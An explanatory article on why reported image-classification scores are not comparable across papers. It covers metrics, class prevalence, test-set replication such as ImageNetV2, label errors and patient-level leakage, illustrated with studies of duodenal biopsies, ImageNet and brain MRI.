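# Comparing image-classification results across papers: why reported scores do not match, and which evaluation protocols would make them comparable

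## What goes into a reported classification score

Image classification assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as forest or cropland in a satellite picture, or healthy or diseased in a tissue sample. The program that does this, called a classifier, is now usually a neural network trained on images that people have labelled. Researchers test it on other labelled images and count how often its answer matches the label. They publish the result as a score, most often an accuracy such as 93%, and compare it with the scores of earlier methods.

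A reported classification score depends on both the classifier and the evaluation protocol, which consists of the test images, the images the classifier could learn from, the rule that turns its output into an answer, and the formula that combines the answers into one number. The same classifier can score differently under two protocols, and a weak classifier can outscore a strong one when their protocols differ.

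### One image on its way to a score

A study of children's biopsies illustrates the stages. In *Assessment of Machine Learning Detection of Environmental Enteropathy and Celiac Disease*, Syed, Al-Boni and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify samples from the duodenum, the first stretch of the small intestine, as celiac disease (an immune reaction to gluten), environmental enteropathy (EE, an inflammation that researchers trace to constant exposure to gut pathogens), or healthy tissue. They had 121 glass slides from 102 patients.

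A physician at the hospital diagnosed EE in a child in Zambia from the tissue and the clinical findings, and that diagnosis became the slide's label, the answer counted as correct. A laboratory had already stained the tissue with hematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that make cell structures visible. The dyes on sale differ between countries, and the slides from Zambia, Pakistan and the United States differed visibly in colour. All the EE slides came from Zambia and Pakistan and all the others from the United States, so a network could classify many slides correctly by recognising the laboratory's colours. Syed and colleagues name this as a likely cause of their high accuracy.

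The slide was too large for the network, so the researchers cut each biopsy into images of 1360 × 1024 pixels, 3118 in all.

A score also depends on the split, the division of the images into training, validation and test sets. During training, the network predicts a class for each training image, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the network's weights. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train or which colour correction to apply. They use the test set only for the final measurement. If they use the same images to choose the settings and to compute the final score, the score tends to be too high, because the chosen settings partly fit the accidents of those images.

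With few patients, a single test set would be tiny, so Syed and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, or folds, and trained ten networks, each time keeping a different fold back for testing. They also kept all images of one patient in the same fold, so the Zambian child's images were used to train nine networks and test the tenth. If some of those images had stayed in the tenth network's training set, a problem researchers call leakage, the network could have recognised the child's tissue or the slide's tint without having learned anything about the disease.

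At test time the network received 15 patches from each image, each 1000 × 1000 pixels: the centre, the four corners, and a horizontal and a vertical mirror image of each. It returned a probability for each of the three classes on every patch, and the researchers averaged each class's probability across the patches. Normally the class with the highest average becomes the prediction. When there are only two classes, researchers often set a decision threshold instead, such as 0.5, and count every output above it as positive. Changing the threshold can change the predictions even if the network stays the same.

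The last stage is counting. Syed and colleagues' predictions were right for 92.1% of images, and for 93.4% of patients when averaged over all of each patient's images. Their abstract reports the per-patient figure.

### The confusion matrix and the scores made from it

Almost all the usual scores start from the confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how many images the classifier put in each predicted class. Suppose a test set holds 100 slides, 20 from celiac patients and 80 from healthy children, and the researcher treats celiac disease as the "positive" class. An invented classifier might produce these counts:

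| | Predicted celiac | Predicted healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly celiac** | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| **Truly healthy** | 9 false positives (FP) | 71 true negatives (TN) |

Four scores follow from them:

| Score | What it measures | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all images classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 87/100 = 0.87 |
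| Precision | share of predicted positives that really are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Recall | share of real positives that the classifier found | TP / (TP + FN) | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32/45 = 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Medical papers often use the term "sensitivity" for recall.

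On the same set of slides, one classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.71. Accuracy is the highest of the four, but a program that called every slide healthy would reach an accuracy of 0.80 without finding a single patient. F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If healthy tissue is the positive class, the same 100 predictions give 71 true positives, 4 false positives and 9 false negatives, and F1 rises to 142/155, or 0.92. Accuracy stays at 0.87 either way. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported F1 of 0.92 unless the paper names the positive class.

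With three or more classes, the matrix has more rows and columns. Accuracy is still the number of correct predictions divided by the number of images. Each class has its own precision, recall and F1, calculated by counting all other classes as negative. Papers differ in how they combine the per-class values into one.

### Why two papers' scores rarely line up

Kowsari, Sali and colleagues (2019), several of whom also worked on the study by Syed and colleagues, describe the same collection of 102 patients, 121 slides and 3118 images in *Diagnosis of Celiac Disease and Environmental Enteropathy on Biopsy Images*. They write that the major problem in comparing results in this field is "the absence of standard data collection protocols". Even when images are collected in the same way, a different choice of training and test sets can change the measured performance. Experiments also use different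 measures, each of which captures only some aspects of what a classifier does.

A side experiment by Syed and colleagues on these slides gives an idea of how much the choice of training set can affect a score. They trained ten networks without any Zambian patients, each time also leaving out a different one of the ten Pakistani patients, and then tested all ten on the 16 patients from Zambia. Seven networks classified between 81% and 99.7% of the Zambian images correctly, and the other three classified 14%, 7% and 0% correctly. The test images and network design were the same throughout. The training sets differed only by one child with EE and by a random allocation of the celiac and healthy images. The test was narrow because every Zambian patient had EE, so accuracy was the same as recall for EE, and a network that labelled every image EE would have scored 100%.

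Kowsari and colleagues define precision in words as "the proportion of correctly predicted positives to all positives", which a reader could take for recall. Only their formula, which has false positives in the denominator, makes clear that they mean precision.

### What their comparison table can show

A few pages later, Kowsari and colleagues rank their own network first in a table of six accuracies. For four of the others, they cite *Duodenal biopsies classification and understanding using convolutional neural networks* (Al Boni, Syed and colleagues, 2019). For the remaining one, they cite *Classification Of Breast Cancer Histology Images Using ALEXNET* (Nawaz, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), which adapted AlexNet, an image-classification network from 2012. The last column below is an addition to their table.

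| Method | Accuracy | Credited to | Images in the credited study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting and reflections | 85.13% | Al Boni and colleagues | duodenum; Pakistan and US |
| Gamma | 90.59% | Al Boni and colleagues | duodenum; Pakistan and US |
| CLAHE | 86.79% | Al Boni and colleagues | duodenum; Pakistan and US |
| Gamma-CLAHE | 86.72% | Al Boni and colleagues | duodenum; Pakistan and US |
| Fine-tuned AlexNet | 89.95% | Nawaz and colleagues | breast |
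| Network with color balancing | 93.39% | Kowsari and colleagues | duodenum; Pakistan, Zambia and US |

The first four rows are the easiest to trust as a group. Gamma correction changes the brightness of an image along a curve, and CLAHE evens out its contrast region by region. Syed and colleagues report that the earlier study compared these colour treatments in a ten-fold cross-validation and found that gamma correction alone worked best. The four figures therefore presumably share their images, folds and network, so the gap of about five and a half points between the first row and the second is evidence about the effect of gamma correction.

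The improvement from there to the last row is less certain. Al Boni and colleagues took their EE cases only from Pakistani infants, whereas Kowsari and colleagues also had 16 slides from Zambia. The last row's score is 2.8 points higher than the gamma row's. Syed and colleagues, whose result is not in the table, provide a closer comparison. They used a network with gamma correction on the wider collection, including the Zambian slides, and got 92.1% per image, 1.3 points below the last row. Their per-patient figure of 93.4% nearly matches the last row's 93.39%, but the two are not directly comparable because they count different things.

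The 93.39% is calculated over patches. Kowsari and colleagues list 66,588 items in their test set, in three classes of almost equal size, but only 18,729 patches remained after they filtered out mostly blank ones, so the test set presumably includes the same patch in several colour versions. They do not state how they separated training patches from test patches, so tissue from one child may be in both sets. They also tested the network twice, first with the colour settings used in training and then with a partly new set, and F1 for healthy tissue fell from 0.91 to 0.87. The comparison table does not identify which test produced the 93.39%, though the per-class figures help a reader work it out.

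The AlexNet row is the strangest because its score, 89.95%, matches none of the accuracies in the cited paper's abstract. There, Nawaz and colleagues report 75.73% for patches and 81.25% for whole images on their validation set, and 57% for whole images on the hidden test set of a public competition. Kowsari and colleagues may have retrained the AlexNet method on their own duodenal patches. In that case the row could be among the fairest in the table, even though the cited study is about breast images, since both networks would have been tested on the same images. But they describe no such run, and without its settings a reader cannot judge whether the older method was tested fairly. Alternatively, they may have copied the number from somewhere in the breast study. Then the two rows cover different organs and different lists of classes, so their order doesn't show which network is better.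 The mismatch with the abstract makes retraining more likely, but that is a guess, and the table should state where the number came from.

The breast data also show how far a score can move when only the test images change. *BACH* (Aresta, Araújo and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition they come from. Competitors received 400 labelled images in four classes: normal, benign, and two kinds of carcinoma. The organisers then scored every entry by plain accuracy on 100 further images from other patients, and withheld the labels for those images. The AlexNet method of Nawaz and colleagues scored 24 points lower on these 100 images than on its validation images, a drop about seven times its margin behind first place in the duodenal table.

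*Hierarchical ResNeXt Models for Breast Cancer Histology Image Classification* (Koné and Boulmane, 2018) reports a score of 0.99 on a quarter of the labelled images, which Koné and Boulmane set aside themselves, and 0.81 on the competition organisers' hidden test set. They came eighth of 51 teams on that test set, where the best entry scored 0.87. A comparison table that used the 0.99 would put the eighth-placed system 12 points above the winner. Part of the drop may come from having images of the same patient in both the training and held-out sets. The organisers gave only partial information on which training images belonged to which patient, so competitors could not reliably keep a patient's images together. The ranking on the hidden test set is meaningful because all the teams classified the same 100 images and the organisers scored them with the same formula.

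*Celiac Disease Deep Learning Image Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Carreras, 2024) reports 99.7% accuracy on duodenal images, six points above the highest accuracy in the 2019 table. Its three classes are celiac disease, normal small intestine and unspecified duodenal inflammation. They do not include EE, which pathologists find hard to tell from celiac disease. The higher accuracy may reflect a better network or an easier task, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

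### An older complaint

Kowsari and colleagues cite Yang's "An evaluation of statistical approaches to text categorization" (1999) for their remark that different training and test sets make results inconsistent. Text categorization, the sorting of documents by subject, had this problem well before image classifiers were in wide use. Yang found that differences between versions of a collection can seriously distort results, for example when researchers leave unlabelled documents in the training or test set and treat them as negative examples. Yang also found that it helps to score classifiers both by how they rank the possible categories and by their yes-or-no decisions, because using both shows the effect of the threshold. Kowsari (2020) summarises the paper in a doctoral dissertation, *Diagnosis and Analysis of Celiac Disease and Environmental Enteropathy on Biopsy Images*, but writes of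 images where Yang dealt with texts.

Counting unlabelled items as negatives can lower a classifier's measured precision even when it makes no new mistakes. In the invented celiac example, a researcher adds 20 slides that no pathologist has examined. Five come from children with celiac disease, and the classifier flags exactly those five. If the researcher counts every unlabelled slide as healthy, the five correct answers enter the matrix as false positives, and precision drops from 16/25 (0.64) to 16/30 (0.53).

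## Test images gathered and labelled in different ways

In the celiac example, precision fell when the researcher counted 20 unexamined slides as healthy, although the classifier had not changed. The people who build a test set make many such decisions before any classifier is tested. These decisions form the data-collection protocol, which covers where the images come from, which equipment makes them, which images qualify, which classes exist, who labels the images and by what rule, and how many images each class receives. Two teams can make these decisions differently and still describe their task in the same words.

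Images from different sources are often made with different equipment. In the duodenal study by Syed and colleagues, the slides from each country had their own tint. A classifier trained on one laboratory's colours can lose accuracy on another's, even if the disease looks the same. Inclusion rules determine how hard the test is. A team that discards blurred, cropped or doubtful images keeps mostly easy ones, which raises every classifier's accuracy.

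The class list matters because some classes are harder to tell apart than others. ImageNet, the collection of web photographs that researchers most often use to test classifiers of everyday images, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that some pairs of classes have no visible difference, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined the 269 classes of wild animals with the help of expert ecologists and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with another class.

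The labelling rule can make a correct answer count as wrong. ImageNet's images came from web searches for each class name, and people then checked whether that class appeared in each image. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard therefore has only the label of the class whose search returned it. If that class was "desk", a classifier that answers "monitor" gets no credit.

### How the share of positives changes precision and F1

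Prevalence, written *p*, is the share of test images that belong to the positive class. Specificity is recall for the negative class, or the share of negative images that the classifier labels negative. Recall and specificity are each calculated within one class, so neither changes if a team adds more images of the same kind to the other class. Precision is calculated from both classes, so adding those images changes it.

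A test set of *N* images holds *pN* positives, of which the classifier finds recall × *pN*. It also holds (1 − *p*)*N* negatives, of which the classifier wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)*N*. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels:

precision = recall · *p* / (recall · *p* + (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to one classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, tested on 10,000 images each time.

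| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

One paper could report an F1 of 0.90 and another an F1 of 0.15 for the same program, and both could be correct. Accuracy stays at 0.90 only because recall and specificity are equal here. In general, accuracy equals recall · *p* + specificity · (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positives in the test set, so it moves towards specificity as positives become rarer.

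Accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the images. Suppose a satellite classifier recognises 95% of forest tiles and 50% of wetland tiles. Its accuracy is 0.86 on a test set of 80% forest and 20% wetland, but 0.73 on one with equal shares. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight, would be 0.73 on both.

Changing the class proportions can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all decision thresholds. For example, a hypothetical, more cautious classifier with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.75 at a prevalence of 50%, below the 0.90 of the classifier in the table. At a prevalence of 1%, its F1 is 0.46 and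 the other classifier's is 0.15. The two are equal at a prevalence of about 15%, so a researcher who chooses the class proportions can choose which classifier scores higher. Brabec and colleagues warn of this cherry-picking and recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

Some measures do not depend on the ratio of the classes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. Both quantities are proportions within a class, so *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes the curve as invariant to the class ratio, apart from sampling noise. The area under the curve, AUROC, is invariant too. Precision does depend on the ratio, so researchers have proposed a "normalized precision" for comparing object classes of different frequency, which assumes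 the same ratio for every class.

Test sets for rare conditions often include every positive image but leave out most of the negatives. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), precision and F1 computed directly on such a set are misleading, but anyone who knows the real prevalence can correct them by using it in the formula. The invented celiac classifier has a precision of 0.64 when 20% of the children have the disease, but its precision would be 0.07 if only 1% did.

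Brabec and colleagues argue against discarding test images to make the class proportions match reality, because every discarded image makes the estimates of recall and specificity less certain, and precision at low prevalence is very sensitive to specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 has a precision of 0.48 if it raises one false alarm per 100 negatives, and 0.31 if it raises two. They advise researchers to keep the images, measure recall and specificity as exactly as possible, and calculate precision for whatever prevalence they need.

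The calculation assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, not the kinds of images within each class. Real collections often differ in both. Hospitals that collect chest radiographs, for example, can differ in their equipment as well as in how common pneumonia is among their patients. Recall and specificity then change too, and no formula based on prevalence alone will convert one hospital's score into another's.

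### Two test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Switching hospitals changes many things at once. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a much milder change. They built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing classifiers on both the original and new test sets.

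The first benchmark was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels and come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures sorted by search keyword. Recht and colleagues drew new candidates from the same collection and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling, which the original team had paid students to do. The new set had 2,000 images.

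For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built a new version of the 50,000-image validation set, which most papers use as a test set. They took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, as the original team had done, and limited the search to similar upload dates. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that matched the definition of a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its "selection frequency". The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the old set. They sampled ten new images per class to match that distribution and removed wrong ones by hand. The resulting 10,000 images are now called ImageNetV2.

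Every classifier scored lower on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the models, with their place in the full ranking:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
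| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The order survived almost intact. Where models did change places, as PNASNet and NASNet did, they had been very close to begin with. The new accuracy also followed the old one along a straight line:

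- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The newest models should have gained less on the new images if, as many suspected, later gains fitted only quirks of the old ones, which researchers had tuned models against for about a decade. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might still account for a roughly constant part of every model's drop, which they could not detect from their data. Chance is an unlikely cause of the drop, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one point either way.

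That left some difference between the images themselves as the explanation, and a further experiment showed that a small difference is enough to change scores. Recht and colleagues assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using stricter rules. One contained only images that at least 70% of workers had selected. The other contained the ten most frequently selected images of each class.

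| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the third. That gap is as wide as the accuracy range of all the convolutional networks in the study that outperformed AlexNet. The rule for including images, which a paper might mention only briefly, can therefore affect accuracy as much as years of work on the classifier.

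Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why classifiers keep their ranking across test sets even though their accuracies change. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill *s*, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on that set is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A harder set has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy but does not change their ranking. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which is less plausible for classifiers that learned in very different ways.

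### How much of the ImageNet drop came from the selection procedure

The new ImageNet images were meant to be as easy as the old ones, because Recht and colleagues had matched the selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the matching was flawed, and they explain the flaw with coins. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails.

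Selection frequency is also a noisy measurement when only ten workers judge an image. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre images, and some of them got a high frequency by chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed one round of selection, so a high frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate. When the researchers paired new and original images with equal measured frequencies, the new ones were on average worse examples of their class.

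In a simplified mathematical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the replica becomes a mixture of the original distribution and the unfiltered pool. With *n* workers per image, the original's share of the mixture is *n*/(*n* + α + β), where α and β describe how the frequencies in the pool are spread. If both are 2, this share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40, and it stays below 100% for any finite number of workers.

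Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 workers judge each image in the new set and in a subset of the old one. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73% respectively. Both frequencies were higher this time, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record, but ImageNetV2 now had the lower of the two. Engstrom and colleagues found the same bias in Recht and colleagues' raw data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

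To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. The average gap in their tests was 11.7 points. Using the new measurements directly reduced it to 5.7 points. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced it to 4.6 points, and fitting a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The last figure depends on the form of that model, but even the simplest estimate, which they argue corrects too little, removes half of the gap.

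The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which leaves no good evidence that better models lose less accuracy on new images. Gains still carry over about one for one, so the ranking of models holds, and so does the argument that they were not heavily tuned to the original test set. Much of the drop came from an accident of sampling that made the new images harder. Whatever the reason, a paper that reports accuracy on ImageNetV2 will show a lower number than one that uses the original set.

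### Several right answers and one label

Another proposed explanation concerns the labels. Beyer and colleagues relabelled the original validation set before anyone applied this explanation to ImageNetV2. They collected candidate labels from six image models and kept the old label without review where all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, they asked five people about each candidate label. They dropped 3,163 images that had no accepted label, which left 46,837. Their measure, "ReaL accuracy", counts an answer as correct if it matches any accepted label.

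Among the less accurate half of the models compared, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it went with only 0.51. The class "desktop computer" suggests why. More than three quarters of its images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would agree with ImageNet's own label about 30% of the time, but two leading networks agreed 71.1% of the time. The networks had apparently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling tends to choose. This may also help explain why gains carried over so well to ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues copied the labelling procedure, so the same learned preference would raise scores there too.

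Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models on the original images and on ImageNetV2. Under the usual rule of one correct label, the models lost between 6 and 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the loss was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point. They attribute the difference to the share of images with several valid labels, which they estimate at about 48% in ImageNetV2 and 16% in the original set.

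But different groups made the labels behind those percentages: Beyer and colleagues for the 16%, and Anzaku's group for the 48%. Other researchers, whom Anzaku and colleagues cite, had earlier applied one procedure to 1,000 images from each set and found 30.0% and 34.4%. The true difference between the sets is therefore probably much smaller than 32 points, and part of the narrowing in accuracy may reflect a more generous set of labels for ImageNetV2.

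### Wrong labels and the order of models

Some labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate was 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.83% in ImageNet's validation set and 10.12% in QuickDraw (sketches). These are minimum figures, because the algorithm misses errors. When experts checked ImageNet images that it had not flagged, they found problems with 16%, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true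 error rate is closer to 20%.

Correcting the label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the images that had a wrong label and a clear correct one, NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is expected because a single answer cannot match both the wrong label and its correction, so a model that often matches one has fewer chances to match the other. The method also favours some models, since it used a ResNet-50 to find suspect ImageNet images and suggest the correct labels, and ResNet-50 ranked second on the corrected images.

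The practical effect depends on how common such images are. They made up 2.9% of the cleaned ImageNet set. When Northcutt and colleagues raised that share by removing correctly labelled images, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels at about 9%. Many specialised collections may well have labels that noisy, so small differences between models are less reliable on them than on ImageNet.

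The most thorough relabelling so far comes from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with help from AI models, rewrote class definitions and drew a box around each object. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, found several valid classes in 33.3% of the images, and found no ImageNet object at all in 3.8%. Earlier relabelling efforts found several valid labels in 11.0% to 21.6% of images. These figures differ partly because annotators were given different instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object and later only for those a viewer notices at once, because the first rule made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked.

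The new labels raised scores very unevenly:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Rank among the ten models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP2 | trained on images with captions | 85.82% | 88.43% | 6 → 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose language model that accepts images | 72.54% | 77.64% | 8 → 8 |
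| Qwen3-VL | general-purpose language model that accepts images | 70.95% | 77.04% | 9 → 9 |

Models trained on ImageNet's labels gained little accuracy on the new labels, presumably because they had already learned the patterns in ImageNet's labelling. The others gained more, and EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. Models from different families changed places in the middle of the ranking, where the gaps were small. Volkov and colleagues caution that accuracy on the new labels is not directly comparable to older single-label figures, since a model has more ways to be right when an image has several valid labels.

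The rule for images with no valid label also affects the result. Volkov and colleagues leave these images out. An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), relabelled 625 of the classes and counted every answer on such images as correct. Score changes ranged from −0.1 points for EVA-02 to +10.8 for PaliGemma 2, another language model that accepts images. The images without a valid label were 4.3% of the total. Leaving them out would lower PaliGemma 2's new score from 47.9% to 45.6% and EVA-02's from 90.0% to 89.6%, as calculated from the published figures. Counting every answer as correct raises the scores of weak models most, so part of the narrowing between the families comes from this rule.

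Volkov and colleagues also estimate label errors in test sets that others derived from ImageNet. Among images on which GPT-5.4 and another model gave the same answer, they counted how often the label contradicted it. The rate was 4.74% for ImageNet and 11.15% for ImageNetV2, from which they infer that at least 436 ImageNetV2 images are mislabelled. However, they used corrected labels for ImageNet and uncorrected labels for ImageNetV2, so the rates suggest that ImageNetV2 has many errors but don't show that its labels are worse than ImageNet's original ones. The estimate also depends on the two models being equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful if the images in ImageNetV2 are harder.

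### What carries over from one test set to another

An absolute score does not carry over from one test set to another. PNASNet scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2, and VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the original images. A table comparing those two numbers would put VGG-19 first, although PNASNet beat it by 8.7 points on the original images and by 10.3 on ImageNetV2.

Evidence from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 indicates that a lead of several points in accuracy will almost always carry over to another test set if the same models are run on both sets and were trained on similar data, though a lead of half a point may not. Changing the labels can also reorder models that were trained in different ways, as it did with EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2. For F1 and precision, even a large lead can reverse if prevalence differs between the test sets, so comparing two classifiers on these measures requires the recall and specificity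 of both.

When each paper tests a different classifier on its own images, readers cannot work out from the scores how the classifiers would score on the same images, or even which would score higher. Most medical comparisons are like this. Recht and colleagues could convert scores between their two ImageNet sets, with an error of 0.3 points for ResNet-152 and 1.5 for AlexNet, only because they had run dozens of models on both. Two teams with private collections could make a rough comparison if each trained the same public network in the same way and reported its score next to that of their own classifier. If the public network scores 95% on one collection and 80% on the other, the first collection is probably easier, and readers will know not to attribute the whole difference between the teams' scores to their classifiers.

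## Different ways of dividing images into training and test sets

Two teams can report very different scores on the same images and labels because each team chooses which images to use for training and which for testing. Researchers divide images in four main ways.

| Split | How researchers make it | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The dataset's makers publish fixed lists of training and test images | Performance on that test list after training on that training list |
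| Random | A program assigns each image to training or test by chance | Performance on further images of the same patients, objects or places |
| Cross-validation | A program divides the images into folds, and each fold serves once as the test set | Average performance of a training method across the whole collection |
| Group-disjoint | All images of one patient, slide, object or place go to the same side | Performance on patients, slides, objects or places that were absent from training |

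Ways of dividing images into training and test sets can overlap. A dataset's official split may assign images at random or keep each patient's images together, and so may the folds in cross-validation. If a paper reports only "five-fold cross-validation", readers can't tell whether images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets.

Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, measured how much a random split raises scores on ordinary photographs. They took 4,160 pictures of 172 pieces of household and medical waste, about 24 of each, and sorted them into 23 classes such as syringe and banana peel. In a random split, 155 of the 172 objects appeared in both the training and the test set. Two networks trained from scratch scored 15 to 19 points higher in accuracy on this split than in cross-validation that kept all pictures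 of an object in the same fold. The best network pretrained on ImageNet already had an averaged F1 of 98.8% on unseen objects, so a random split could hardly raise its score.

The pretrained networks' accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower on a second collection, from the city of Dhaka. A split by object estimates performance on new objects photographed in the same way, but not in a new region. The right way to group images before splitting them depends on what will be new when people use the classifier.

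### Images of one patient

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a stack of flat images called slices. Suppose a dataset includes 13 slices from a patient with a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and a random 80% of all slices goes to training. About ten of this patient's slices go to training and three to the test set. From the ten slices labelled "glioma", the network can learn what gliomas have in common, but it can also learn to associate the label with this patient's skull shape, the tumour's position and the scanner's contrast. The three test slices share these features, so the network can classify them correctly by their resemblance to the training slices, which would not work for a new patient. The test score does not distinguish these correct answers from those based on what gliomas have in common.

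A random split almost never avoids this. If one of the 13 slices is in the test set, the chance that the other 12 are also there is 0.2 to the power of 12, or about 1 in 240 million.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, compared the two kinds of split on 3,064 slices from 233 recorded patients with three types of tumour. They used five folds each time and gave the random folds the same sizes and class counts as the patient-disjoint ones. These are the balanced accuracies:

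| Network | Patients kept apart | Slices split at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | +0.043 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | +0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | +0.042 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | +0.032 |

With the random split, ResNet50's average error per class fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. A paper that used this split could report two thirds fewer errors without any improvement in the classifier.

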